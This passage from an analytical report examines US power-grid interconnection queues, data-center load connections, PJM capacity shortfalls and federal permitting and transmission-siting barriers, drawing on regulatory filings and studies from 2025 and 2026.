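These totals measure rated capacity and exclude plants that connect to local distribution lines or serve a single customer behind the meter. They also count a project more than once if its developer has filed requests at several sites to see which is cheapest.

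The waiting times are less certain than the totals because many records lack dates. In the previous edition, Rand and colleagues had signing dates for 15% of PJM's agreements, while ERCOT supplied 57% of the agreements dated 2024. The national median wait can therefore fall just because a fast region reported more of its data. The medians also cover only plants that completed the process. According to Interconnection.fyi, most plants finished in 2025 had applied around 2019 or 2020, so their waits reflect the old rules.

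Speculative requests, often blamed for the 13% completion rate, probably explain only part of it. Some requests were certainly speculative, since a place in the queue used to cost very little. But among the projects whose stage Rand and colleagues could identify, more than a third of withdrawals in 2024 came during the facilities study or after the agreement. By then a developer has spent money on studies and may lose its deposits, so one that never intended to build would usually have left sooner. Rising costs, missing permits or a lack of customers are more likely explanations for these late withdrawals.

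### Why a shorter queue need not mean more plants

S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) puts the queue at 1,740 GW in June 2026, a third below Berkeley Lab's 2023 peak. Part of that difference arises because the two figures come from different sources. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 1,919 GW at the end of the same month, about a quarter below the peak. This is the fairer comparison because Interconnection.fyi supplies Berkeley Lab's data.

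PJM's queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026). Very little of that drop came from plants being finished. *Construction Metrics* (Embert, 2026) shows that PJM put only 14.6 GW into service from the start of 2023 to May 2026. PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog. In May 2026 alone, 353 projects totaling 43 GW left the queue because PJM required everyone still waiting under its old rules to reapply.

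The national queue reached its low point in June partly because PJM was closed to new applications. When PJM reopened, it accepted 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity. By Interconnection.fyi's count, that pushed the national queue back above 2,000 GW, before withdrawals brought it down to 1,980 GW.

Withdrawals can also mean that viable projects have become unprofitable. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* (2026) links the surge of withdrawals in late 2025 partly to that year's tax law, which ended tax credits for renewable power sooner. Suppose a queue holds 100 GW, of which 13 GW would eventually operate. If 33 GW of projects that would never have operated withdraw, the completion rate rises from 13% to 19%, but the country still gets 13 GW. If a tax change drives out some of the viable projects, the queue also shrinks, but the country gets less than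 13 GW.

Signed agreements are a better indication of progress. Capacity with a draft or signed agreement grew from 408 GW at the end of 2024 to 536 GW a year later, and the grid operators in California, Texas, the Midwest and the central plains all signed record amounts in 2025. Waits may also be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi found that plants finished in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025, although half a year of completions is a small sample.

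### Grouped studies, deposits and readiness tests

FERC tried to fix the process in July 2023 with Order 2023, which applies to every regional grid operator except ERCOT. It replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Grid operators must study projects in groups and use a set method to split the upgrade costs among the projects in each group. Developers must put down larger deposits and control 90% of the land they need when they apply, and all of it by the facilities study. Grid operators now face fines for late studies; before, they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time.

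The deposits and penalties seem to drive out weak projects. The Midwestern grid operator MISO introduced an automatic 10% penalty for withdrawing during the first phase of its studies, and about half of the 2023 cluster left just before that phase began. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) reports that MISO attributes these withdrawals to the penalty. Across the country, projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that left in 2024. Earlier withdrawals help the projects behind them by disrupting fewer studies.

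It is harder to tell whether the right projects leave the queue. Campbell and colleagues, who wrote their review for Advanced Energy United, a trade group that favors renewables and storage, suspect that who stays sometimes depends on a company's willingness to take risks. A large developer can risk a deposit on a mediocre project, while a small developer with a better project may be unable to.

They also find no strong evidence yet that connections have become faster. MISO's study cycle should take about a year but has been taking three to four, and delays have continued even though software now does much of the first phase. Its 2022 cluster of proposed projects held more capacity than the region's entire demand, which made the model hard to solve and each withdrawal more disruptive. MISO has since capped the amount it studies in each cycle, which can shorten the study but not necessarily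 the wait for projects left out. The 2025 cluster filled up at about 78 GW, and another 31 GW had to wait for the next one.

Most grid operators had begun grouping projects before the order took effect, so the order's own effect is hard to isolate. Grouping also does not add grid capacity, which Campbell and colleagues call a major constraint in every region that the connection process alone cannot fix. The environmental group NRDC reaches a similar conclusion for PJM. Its *Unlocking the Grid* identifies 59 network upgrades since 2018 that PJM's studies repeatedly found necessary and that were repeatedly associated with withdrawn projects. With faster studies, the developers of those projects would have learned sooner that they could not afford to connect.

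### Connecting first and curtailing later

ERCOT's connect-and-manage policy avoids much of this problem by letting plants connect before grid upgrades are finished. In return, plants accept curtailment, which means they can be ordered to reduce their output when lines are full. A solar farm that connects two years before an upgrade is ready, and loses 15% of its output until then, sells 1.7 years' worth of power that it would not have sold if it had waited.

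The practice has a good record. Since 2010, ERCOT projects have taken an average of 23 months from request to agreement, compared with about 36 months for projects seeking firm service elsewhere. By the end of 2024, 22% of the capacity requested in ERCOT from 2000 to 2019 was operating, the highest share of any region. ERCOT's queue has grown to 421 GW by Wilson's count, but Campbell and colleagues found no backlog of studies there in April 2026.

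Other regions already let plants choose non-firm service, but this has not shortened their requests much. Rand and colleagues found that requests for non-firm service took 35 months on average, and the difference from firm service was not statistically significant. Offering non-firm service is therefore not enough to match ERCOT's speed, likely because these plants still go through the same studies as other plants and may be waiting behind the same restudies.

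Under ERCOT's approach, a shortage of transmission lines limits how much power plants can sell after they connect, rather than delaying their connection. West Texas has long had too little transmission for its wind and solar farms. ERCOT recently approved more than $30 billion of very high-voltage lines, mainly to serve large electricity users, and these should also help the farms sell more of their power. Until 2026, ERCOT's electricity customers paid for the equipment that connected new generators. Developers now pay any cost above a standard allowance, which is $20 million for high-voltage connections.

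### Fast tracks

FERC approved PJM's newest fast track for connection requests in June 2026. PJM will accept up to ten requests a year for two years, each for at least 250 MW from a plant that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Projects also need backing from the state authority that approves power plant sites. Energy Central reports that PJM expects to take about ten months from application to agreement. PJM has since proposed a broader process that would halve study times for both power plants and large electricity users.

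Ten projects of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW a year, although larger ones could add much more. Opponents, including clean-energy groups, state officials and the power producer Vistra, object that the minimum size shuts out many renewable projects, that the rules could favor utilities and that the work could delay the regular studies.

MISO's experience gives some support to these objections. The first two rounds of its fast track selected 25 projects totaling about 12 GW, three-quarters of it from gas plants. Applicants need a regulator to confirm that the project meets a local need, and independent companies can't request that confirmation directly. MISO also studies fast-track and ordinary projects in separate models, so both models may count the same spare capacity on a line. MISO denies that this directly affects the ordinary studies, but the same capacity can't serve both groups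 of projects in full.

The shortage of power lines also limits the fast tracks. PJM used an earlier fast track to select projects that would improve reliability, then studied them and assigned them high grid upgrade costs. Campbell and colleagues interpret the high costs as a sign that the grid had little spare capacity for these projects.

### Selling places in the queue

Order 2023 has already replaced first-come, first-served rules in most of the country, so the Works in Progress argument for auctioning early studies is partly out of date. It is still right that price plays almost no part in deciding who goes first.

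One difficulty is that developers would bid before they knew their upgrade costs. In the four-plant example, each plant's cost ranged from nothing to $30 million, depending on which others stayed. A sensible bidder would allow for the worst case, and the highest bid might come from the company with the most money rather than the best project. Utilities could also have an advantage if regulators let them recover the cost of a winning bid from customers.

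SPP, on the central plains, will instead plan new lines first and then charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt to use them. Campbell and colleagues consider this the most promising of the current reforms because developers would know most of the cost before they apply. They also warn that too high a fee could leave only the largest developers, while too low a fee could let speculation continue. Unlike an auction of early studies, the plan includes new lines, but developers will still have to wait for SPP to build them.

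### After approval in PJM

A plant that gets through the queue may still never operate. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 57 GW has cleared PJM's studies, but that about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements have ended before starting operation since 2020, largely because of refused permits, late equipment or failed financing. Gas plants made up 13.5 GW of that, so the losses were not limited to speculative solar farms. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permits accounted for 29% of changes to project milestones, and supply chains for 23%. The article cites a PJM discussion paper of May 2026, *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*.

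In April 2026, PJM (2026) told Pennsylvania state senators that projects totaling about 57 GW had connection agreements. Elsewhere PJM gives 54 GW, which includes agreements that it has offered but developers have not signed. The signed total was 51 GW by August, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). News From The States reports that PJM has completed agreements for 103 GW since 2020, of which 23 GW has entered service. Subtracting that 23 GW and the 24 GW of terminated projects leaves 56 GW, which is roughly consistent with PJM's figures.

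PJM's *Construction Metrics* (2025) lists 330 requests since 2023 from developers seeking to change a deadline in their agreements. Of these, 101 (31%) cited permitting and 78 (24%) cited materials. Each request counts equally, whether it is for a two-month extension for a small solar farm or a two-year extension for a large gas plant. Developers also supply the reasons themselves, and have some incentive to choose ones outside their control because PJM can reject requests, as it did with 71 of them. The figures show that permits are a common reason for delay, but not how much of the lost time they caused.

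In May 2026, Embert listed about 50 GW of signed projects that were not yet fully in service. About 26 GW was still in engineering and procurement, 16 GW was under construction and nearly 8 GW was suspended. Developers had withdrawn another 9.8 GW since January. PJM put 3 GW into service in 2025, and at that rate the listed projects would take more than 16 years to complete.

PJM concludes that its own process is no longer the obstacle. Jason Connell, its vice president of planning, wants attention to move to "clearing real hurdles to construction" such as permits. A new combined-cycle gas plant also costs roughly twice as much to build as before, according to Graf (2026) in *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, a presentation of the May paper.

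The queue may have caused some of the delays that now follow it. Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed developers for a 2024 study of the grid operator PJM. Many had stopped work on permits and equipment because they didn't know when their connection studies would end, St. John reports in *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. Steps that could have overlapped then had to run one after another, while inflation changed the projects' economics. GridLab, an energy analysis group, likewise argues that even a serious developer could not have kept a project begun in 2021 on its original budget through a five-year wait.

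The utilities' part of the work is often late as well. Halcyon, a company that analyzes utility data, found that upgrades for new power plants in PJM were far more likely to miss their completion dates than other grid projects. Silverman says this is because utilities earn a regulated profit on their own investments but not on upgrades that developers pay for, so scarce equipment goes to their own projects first. In MISO, transmission owners account for about 40% of the delays after signing, and regulatory problems for 18%. PJM's 29% for permits therefore shouldn't be treated as a national figure. Even where permits are issued on time, a finished plant may have to wait for the utility to connect it.

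## Why data centers wait for grid power

Data centers also wait for the grid, often for the same lines and transformers as power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common case in which a utility tells a developer that it can supply 500 MW in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers, high-voltage breakers or network upgrades sooner. Many utilities pay no penalty for being late, while the developer may have posted large deposits or promised to pay for the power even if it doesn't use it.

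CSIS sees no spare grid capacity for data centers, while the Duke report finds enough for them in all but a few hours of the year. Data centers have to wait for new power plants if the grid is short of capacity, but regulators could connect many of them before then if the main problem is a lack of rules for using existing capacity.

### How a utility studies a large load

A developer usually applies to the local utility rather than to the grid operator. The application gives the site, the maximum demand and a schedule for how demand will rise as each building opens. Engineers then run a study much like the one for a power plant, but they assume the data center draws full power when other customers' demand is at its highest. If equipment would overload or the voltage would drop too far, they design a network upgrade.

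Data centers may switch to backup generators during a grid disturbance. If several large sites do this at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. PJM has proposed thresholds within which data centers would have to stay connected.

The type of service determines how much of this work must be finished before a data center can draw power. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a large data center on PJM's ordinary firm service would probably have to wait for every network upgrade needed to serve it reliably, even one that matters in only a few hours a year. With interim non-firm service, the data center could start earlier and cut its demand in those hours until the upgrade was complete.

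### Why one project appears in several forecasts

A developer doesn't know in advance which utility will offer power first, so it makes sense to apply to several and choose the best offer. Each utility then adds the request to its own forecast, and PJM combines the forecasts. If a company applies to four utilities for a single 500 MW data center, and each utility assumes a 50% chance of getting the project, the regional forecast rises by 1,000 MW, twice what the data center could use. Each utility's estimate may look reasonable because the utility can't see the other three applications.

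Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports that PJM's executives consider such forecasts irrationally high, though they still expect demand to grow by 17% by 2030. PJM uses the forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy and how fast to expand the grid, so an application for a data center that nobody will build can raise the price of electricity for everyone else.

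### How PJM calculates its shortfall

In its auction for the year starting in June 2027, PJM bought about 134.5 GW of accredited capacity, which left a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6,517 MW. Sellers offered only another 810 MW, at prices above the cap, so raising the cap to accept those offers would not have closed the shortfall.

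The July 2026 auction, for the following year, ended almost the same way. PJM bought 138.3 GW, the margin was again 14.4%, and the deficit grew to 6,831 MW. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) contains enough detail to reproduce the result. The target of 20% applies to rated capacity, and PJM counts an average of 78.34% of a plant's rating, so each megawatt of forecast peak demand requires 1.20 × 0.7834 = 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity. The figures imply a forecast peak of 165,954 MW. Then

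required capacity = 165,954 × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

shortfall = 156,013 − (138,318 + 10,864) = 6,831 MW

where the 10,864 MW belongs to utilities that arrange their own supply outside the auction. On the same arithmetic, a data center that draws 1,000 MW at the peak adds 940 MW to the requirement.

The margins in the table cover the whole region, including those utilities, so they are slightly higher than 14.4%.

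| Year starting in June | Target margin | Margin obtained | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.7% | 21.5% | $140 |
| 2024 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $29 |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $270 |
| 2026 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329 |
| 2027 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333 |
| 2028 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325 |

The reserve margin for 2028 would have just met the target for 2021. PJM has since raised the target. It has also changed how it counts capacity, partly to account for winter storms that disable many plants at once. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from stricter assumptions about risk, not from data centers. If those assumptions are right, the older margins provided less protection than they appeared to.

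High prices have so far brought in little new supply. New plants and expansions contributed 525 MW in the July auction. Total supply rose by 3.7 GW, mainly because PJM gave existing plants more credit and owners held fewer of them out of the auction. The requirement rose by 3.6 GW, although the forecast peak rose by only 1.4 GW.

The auction came too late for builders to respond. PJM normally holds it more than three years ahead, but this one took place only 23 months before the start of the year it covered, and construction alone took over three years at Entergy's Bridge City plant. So although the result is good evidence of how much capacity will exist in 2028, it is poor evidence of how much developers would build at $325 if they had time. PJM warns that the price cap may also discourage investment. It has scheduled the next auction, which covers the year starting in June 2029, for December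 2026.

PJM blames the shortage on physical barriers more than regulatory ones. Owners closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, which used up the region's surplus just before demand rose sharply, and a gigawatt of data centers can now appear in 12 to 18 months. But PJM also says that plants able to open by June 2027 had probably applied for a connection between 2015 and 2021. Their investors were looking at the low prices of that period. A faster connection queue would have let some developers apply later, when they could see the demand coming, so PJM's account implies that the queue is partly to blame.

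### What a thin margin does to new connections

Missing the target does not automatically stop PJM's utilities from connecting customers. In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for market abuses, filed a complaint seeking a queue that would keep large loads off the grid until enough power plants and lines existed to serve them. FERC later denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider. The target is cautious, designed to limit shortages to one event in ten years. After the July auction, PJM (2026) said that the shortfall meant smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily a failure to serve customers.

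The margin therefore limits growth less directly, by raising prices and making utilities reluctant to promise firm service. It has also led PJM to propose that new data centers bring their own supply or accept interruptions.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues treat the margin as closer to a hard limit. They calculate each region's headroom as its accredited supply minus its peak demand and required reserves, and find that the US total is already near zero and will be negative by 2027. They expect the country to add barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, which data centers must share with factories and other new customers, while developers add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 alone. But they concede that utilities often struggle to work out their own headroom and that the best developers find "hidden" capacity, so the limit is partly a lack of information.

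The shortfall is also very sensitive to the demand forecast. PJM would meet its target if peak demand were 7.3 GW lower (6,831 MW divided by 0.9401), a change of just over 4%. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who think the gap could shrink to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. If lower forecasts explain the whole difference, expected peak demand has fallen by about 6.6 GW since July.

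It is unclear whether the lower forecasts reflect weaker demand or delayed projects. After an earlier cut to PJM's forecast, R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* argued that the deficit could turn into a surplus by 2027 and questioned whether there was a crisis. Utility Dive reported that Jefferies attributed the same cut to "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand". A transformer shortage that delays a data center from 2028 to 2030 lowers the 2028 forecast, just as removing a duplicate application does. A smaller projected shortfall could therefore result from expansion delays rather than indicate that they are easing.

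### Room outside the hours of peak demand

A grid that can meet its highest peak has unused capacity for the rest of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated this unused capacity in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), the source of the roughly 100 GW figure. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas covering about 95% of the country's peak, and assumed that each area could meet its highest past seasonal peaks. They then added a constant new demand and calculated how much of it the new customers would have to give up to keep total demand below those peaks.

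In a hypothetical area with a peak demand of 10,000 MW, new data centers want 1,000 MW around the clock. If existing demand exceeds 9,000 MW for 100 hours a year, by an average of 400 MW, the data centers must give up 100 × 400 = 40,000 megawatt-hours a year to keep total demand within the existing peak. That is a little under 0.5% of the 8.76 million megawatt-hours they would otherwise use.

Across the 22 areas, Norris and colleagues found room for 98 GW if new customers gave up 0.5% of their annual energy, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. At 0.5%, data centers would have to reduce their use somewhat in about 177 hours a year, or 2% of the time, usually for about two hours at a stretch. PJM accounted for 18 GW of the 98 GW, well over twice its shortfall.

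The estimate leaves out local transmission limits, a serious omission because data centers cluster. Spare generation in Ohio doesn't help a site in Northern Virginia if the lines between them are full. The study also doesn't simulate how quickly power plants can change their output. Owners shut plants down for repairs in spring and autumn, so some of the capacity that meets an August peak is unavailable in April. Growth in other demand would also use up the spare capacity. The 98 GW is best read as an upper limit on what flexibility could achieve with today's plants, and developers could probably connect considerably less.

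### Whether data centers can cut their demand

The best-known trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald AI, a software company, worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility to cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours when demand on the grid was high. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept urgent ones running at an acceptable speed.

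That result is encouraging but small-scale, since 256 chips draw well under a megawatt. A 25% cut would also be too little at the worst moments in the Duke calculation. When existing customers' demand equals the old peak, there is no spare capacity and new customers have to stop drawing power from the grid, so the data centers would need batteries or backup generators for those hours. PJM accepts that AI work seems much more flexible than older data-center work, but wants the industry to show how flexible it is.

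Some AI companies already tolerate interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself aim for only 99% availability and have no backup generators. A 99% target allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Losing 0.5% of annual energy, equivalent to 44 hours at full power, could fit within that limit, although breakdowns have to fit within it too.

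Accepting occasional power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection should appeal to most developers. A data center that waits one year for firm service loses as much computing as it would by losing 0.5% each year for 200 years. If few developers have accepted such an arrangement, it is more likely because most grid operators didn't offer it, or because local lines were full in too many hours, than because developers didn't want it.

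### Federal attempts to write the rules

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 MW. In its summary of the proposal, FERC asks whether data centers that agree to curtail should get faster studies, possibly within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of their upgrades. FERC could not turn this early-stage proposal into a binding rule without further steps. The proposal also raised a legal problem, because a data center's connection falls partly under the states' authority and partly under FERC's.

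FERC first dealt with a narrower case: data centers that connect directly to a power plant on PJM's grid. In December 2025, it found PJM's rules for these sites unfair and ordered new kinds of service, including interim non-firm service, for customers willing to limit how much power they take from the grid. FERC largely upheld that order in June 2026, the National Law Review reports.

Meanwhile, PJM was working on a plan for all large loads. In a January letter, the board of PJM (2026) proposed a faster connection process for data centers that bring new generation with them. Those that didn't could still connect, but PJM would curtail them before taking emergency measures that affect other customers.

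On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators other than ERCOT to defend their rules for large loads or change them. They had 30 days to report on whether they had enough generation and 60 days to respond to the orders, according to White & Case. FERC left the national rulemaking open for the parts of the country without a grid operator. The orders did less than the Trump administration had wanted, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the operators as being on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

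PJM's board settled on a four-part package on July 27, POWER Magazine reports, but two of its main parts soon ran into trouble. One was a single large purchase of capacity to fill the shortfall, with contracts of up to 15 years. PJM had planned to take offers from September 30, but on September 29 FERC accepted most of the plan and suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports the chair's criticism of the situation. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a revised version that charges areas according to their growth in large loads. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10. That leaves about a year before the shortfall begins, which is too little time to build a gas plant, so the dispute over cost has limited what PJM can buy in time.

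The other part was the rule for curtailing data centers that don't bring their own supply. FERC rejected most of this rule on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) gives two reasons: the rule intruded on the states' authority, and it appeared to discriminate between customers. FERC had pressed PJM to serve flexible customers faster, then rejected PJM's main method of making customers flexible. The two decisions are legally consistent because offering customers non-firm service is different from imposing it, but PJM had to start again a year after the Energy Secretary's proposal.

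Grid operators filed the next round of plans in November, five in all according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that operators other than PJM focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and making costs easier to see.

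### Studying power plants and data centers together

PJM's new Fast Energization proposal would put power plants and large loads through the same study and cut the projected interconnection process time from two years to one. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), quick screening rounds would first give developers a rough idea of what to expect. Developers would then have to commit money and prove they were ready, earlier than under the present rules. PJM would study the remaining projects and could offer data centers interim service while utilities built the upgrades.

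Joint studies can avoid upgrades as well as paperwork. If an 800 MW gas plant and an 800 MW data center are studied separately, the plant may appear to overload the lines that carry power out of the area, and the data center may appear to overload the lines that carry power in. If they are next to each other and studied together, these effects largely cancel out. Engineers still have to allow for a breakdown at the plant, so a data center that wants firm service may need the incoming lines upgraded anyway, while one that agrees to shut down along with the plant may not.

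Combining the studies could also slow both, because data-center developers are known to apply in several places at once. If the data center moves to Texas, the gas plant needs its outgoing lines after all, and PJM has to repeat the study for the plant and its neighbors. Every project would then depend on customers' decisions as well as those of rival generators. PJM is relying on the earlier deposits and readiness tests to remove weak projects before the main study. Similar measures at MISO have driven out many projects, but its studies are still behind schedule.

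Even if the process works as designed, it shortens only the study, which is one part of the wait. PJM acknowledges that power plants and transmission lines are opening too slowly, and says study time is the part its planners can influence. It has asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. A project that entered a one-year study that spring would finish the study in spring 2028, and its upgrades would still have to be built.

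## How much time permits, lawsuits and power line siting take

Developers in PJM cite permitting in about three in ten requests to move a deadline. The permits may come from a federal agency, a state commission or a county board, and Congress can speed up only some of them, so it matters who causes the delay. In *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson blames "a broken federal permitting system" and activists who use the courts to kill projects. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) dismisses both explanations as myths. The burden of review is so uneven that each side can find examples to support its view.

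### What triggers a federal review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, covers "major federal actions". A privately funded project triggers the law only if a federal agency has to make a decision about it, such as whether to lease part of the seabed, allow a line across federal land or permit the filling of a wetland. The agency then chooses one of three levels of review.

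- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as replacing equipment inside a substation. The agency checks that nothing unusual applies and moves on.

- An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects could be significant. If the agency finds that they would not be, it can approve the project.

- An environmental impact statement is the full study. The agency asks the public what to examine, publishes a draft that compares alternatives, takes comments, answers them in a final version and then decides.

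Full environmental impact statements are rare. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were environmental assessments and less than 1% were impact statements. Those shares cover all federal actions, including a lot of minor maintenance. Adelman's earlier study, *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2023), is more useful for power projects. It found that less than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a comprehensive federal environmental review or a project-specific federal environmental permit.

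NEPA requires an agency to study environmental harm but not to prevent it. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, restrict what an agency can approve, and agencies often use the NEPA study to gather evidence for those decisions. State or local agencies usually issue air permits for on-site power plants under a separate law.

### How long a full review takes

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality timed 1,276 environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The median time from the official announcement to the decision was 3.5 years, but a minority took far longer, which raised the average to 4.5 years. A quarter took 2.2 years or less, and a quarter took six years or more.

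A newer White House estimate puts the average impact statement at 4.2 years and about 1,700 pages, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). That average is little evidence of how long reviews take under the current rules. In June 2023, Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. A review that began then and took 4.2 years would not finish until August 2027, so the slow statements in the average must have started before the deadlines were set.

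The 2023 changes came in a law to raise the federal debt ceiling. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Major Changes to Federal Permitting and the National Environmental Policy Act* also lists page limits and permission for developers to write their own impact statements, which the agency must still check. The trade group BCSE notes in a brief that the law did not address transmission or the courts.

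Permitting deadlines are hard to enforce. An agency can extend a deadline after consulting the developer, and a developer can ask a court to impose a schedule, but few companies want to sue the office whose approval they need. An understaffed agency can also delay the start of the clock by asking for more information before it accepts an application as complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to pay for enough staff if it wants agencies to do permitting well, and that need would remain even if AI drafted the documents.

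A long review doesn't always delay a project. The median power project takes five years to get through the interconnection queue, so a 3.5-year review that starts on the same day adds no delay. But for the developers in Silverman's interviews who had put off permit work, the full review time added to their time in the queue.

### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

Estimates of how often NEPA reviews end up in court range from a fraction of 1% to nearly two-thirds. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) puts the rate at about one review in 450. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers only large projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 31% of the transmission lines, 38% of the wind projects, half of the pipelines and nearly two-thirds of the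 solar projects.

The two results are compatible. Suppose agencies make 10,000 decisions, of which 100 need an impact statement, and opponents sue over 30 of those and nothing else. They have challenged 30% of the full statements but only 0.3% of all decisions. The low rate shows that the typical federal action faces no lawsuit. A lender deciding whether to finance a big solar farm in the desert would look at the high rate. Neither rate covers most solar farms, because they are on private land.

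The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors permitting reform, found in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) that agencies won about 80% of the NEPA cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the appeal. If opponents sue over 31% of transmission lines and win a fifth of the time, agencies lose in court over only about 6% of lines. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from studies of different cases and many lawsuits never reach an appeal.

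Not all of the 4.2 years is delay, either. A company can keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop, but it may have trouble borrowing money while it could still lose its permit. The fear of losing in court also affects projects before anyone sues, because agencies write longer reviews to protect themselves. Nobody has measured that effect well, and it is probably the best reason to think that litigation matters more than the 6% suggests.

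In May 2025, the Supreme Court made these cases harder for challengers to win. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal rail regulator had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court rejected it for paying too little attention to the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed without dissent. They told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and how deeply, and held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects. The agencies' 80% success rate predates the ruling and has probably risen since.

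### Why power lines are harder to approve than pipelines

A company that wants to build a gas pipeline across several states applies to FERC. If FERC approves, the company can buy land along the whole route at a court-set price, even from owners who refuse to sell. An electric line over the same route generally needs approval from each state. Each state's commission considers how the line would benefit its own residents, and a state in the middle may get towers on its land while the power goes to other states.

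Massachusetts ran into this problem when it tried to import hydropower from Quebec. New Hampshire rejected the first proposed line in 2018. Massachusetts then chose a route through Maine, where voters passed a measure to block the line in November 2021, after construction had begun. A jury decided in 2023 that the developer had earned the right to finish, and the line went into service in January 2026. A faster federal review would not have prevented New Hampshire's rejection or Maine's vote.

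Congress responded to such refusals in 2005 by giving FERC backstop siting authority, the power to approve a line itself if a state did not. FERC could use this authority only in corridors that the Energy Department had designated. In 2009, an appeals court ruled that FERC could step in when a state failed to decide but not when it refused, and in 2011 another court threw out the first corridors. In 2021, Congress restored FERC's power to overrule a refusal, but by the end of 2025 FERC had not used its backstop authority to approve a line.

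Even states that want a line have to agree on who pays for it. Take an imaginary $3 billion line that crosses three states.

| State | Benefit | Gain if costs are split equally | Gain if costs follow benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.83 billion |
| B | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | $0.07 billion |
| C | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.60 billion |

An equal split gives state B a good reason to refuse. If each state *i* instead pays in proportion to its benefit,

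cost to state *i* = $3 billion × *bᵢ* / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃),

then every state comes out ahead whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. But somebody has to estimate the benefits. If A convinces the others that its benefit is only $1.5 billion, its bill falls from $1.67 billion to $1.29 billion and C pays most of the difference. Every state therefore has a reason to hire consultants who find small benefits.

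Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part" of the 2026 permitting bill (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). Harder hopes it will lead to more cooperation and less finger-pointing.

The country has been building few long power lines. *Fewer New Miles* (Grid Strategies and Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, 2025) counts lines of 345 kilovolts and above, the size that moves bulk power between cities and regions.

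| Period | New miles per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | About 1,700 |
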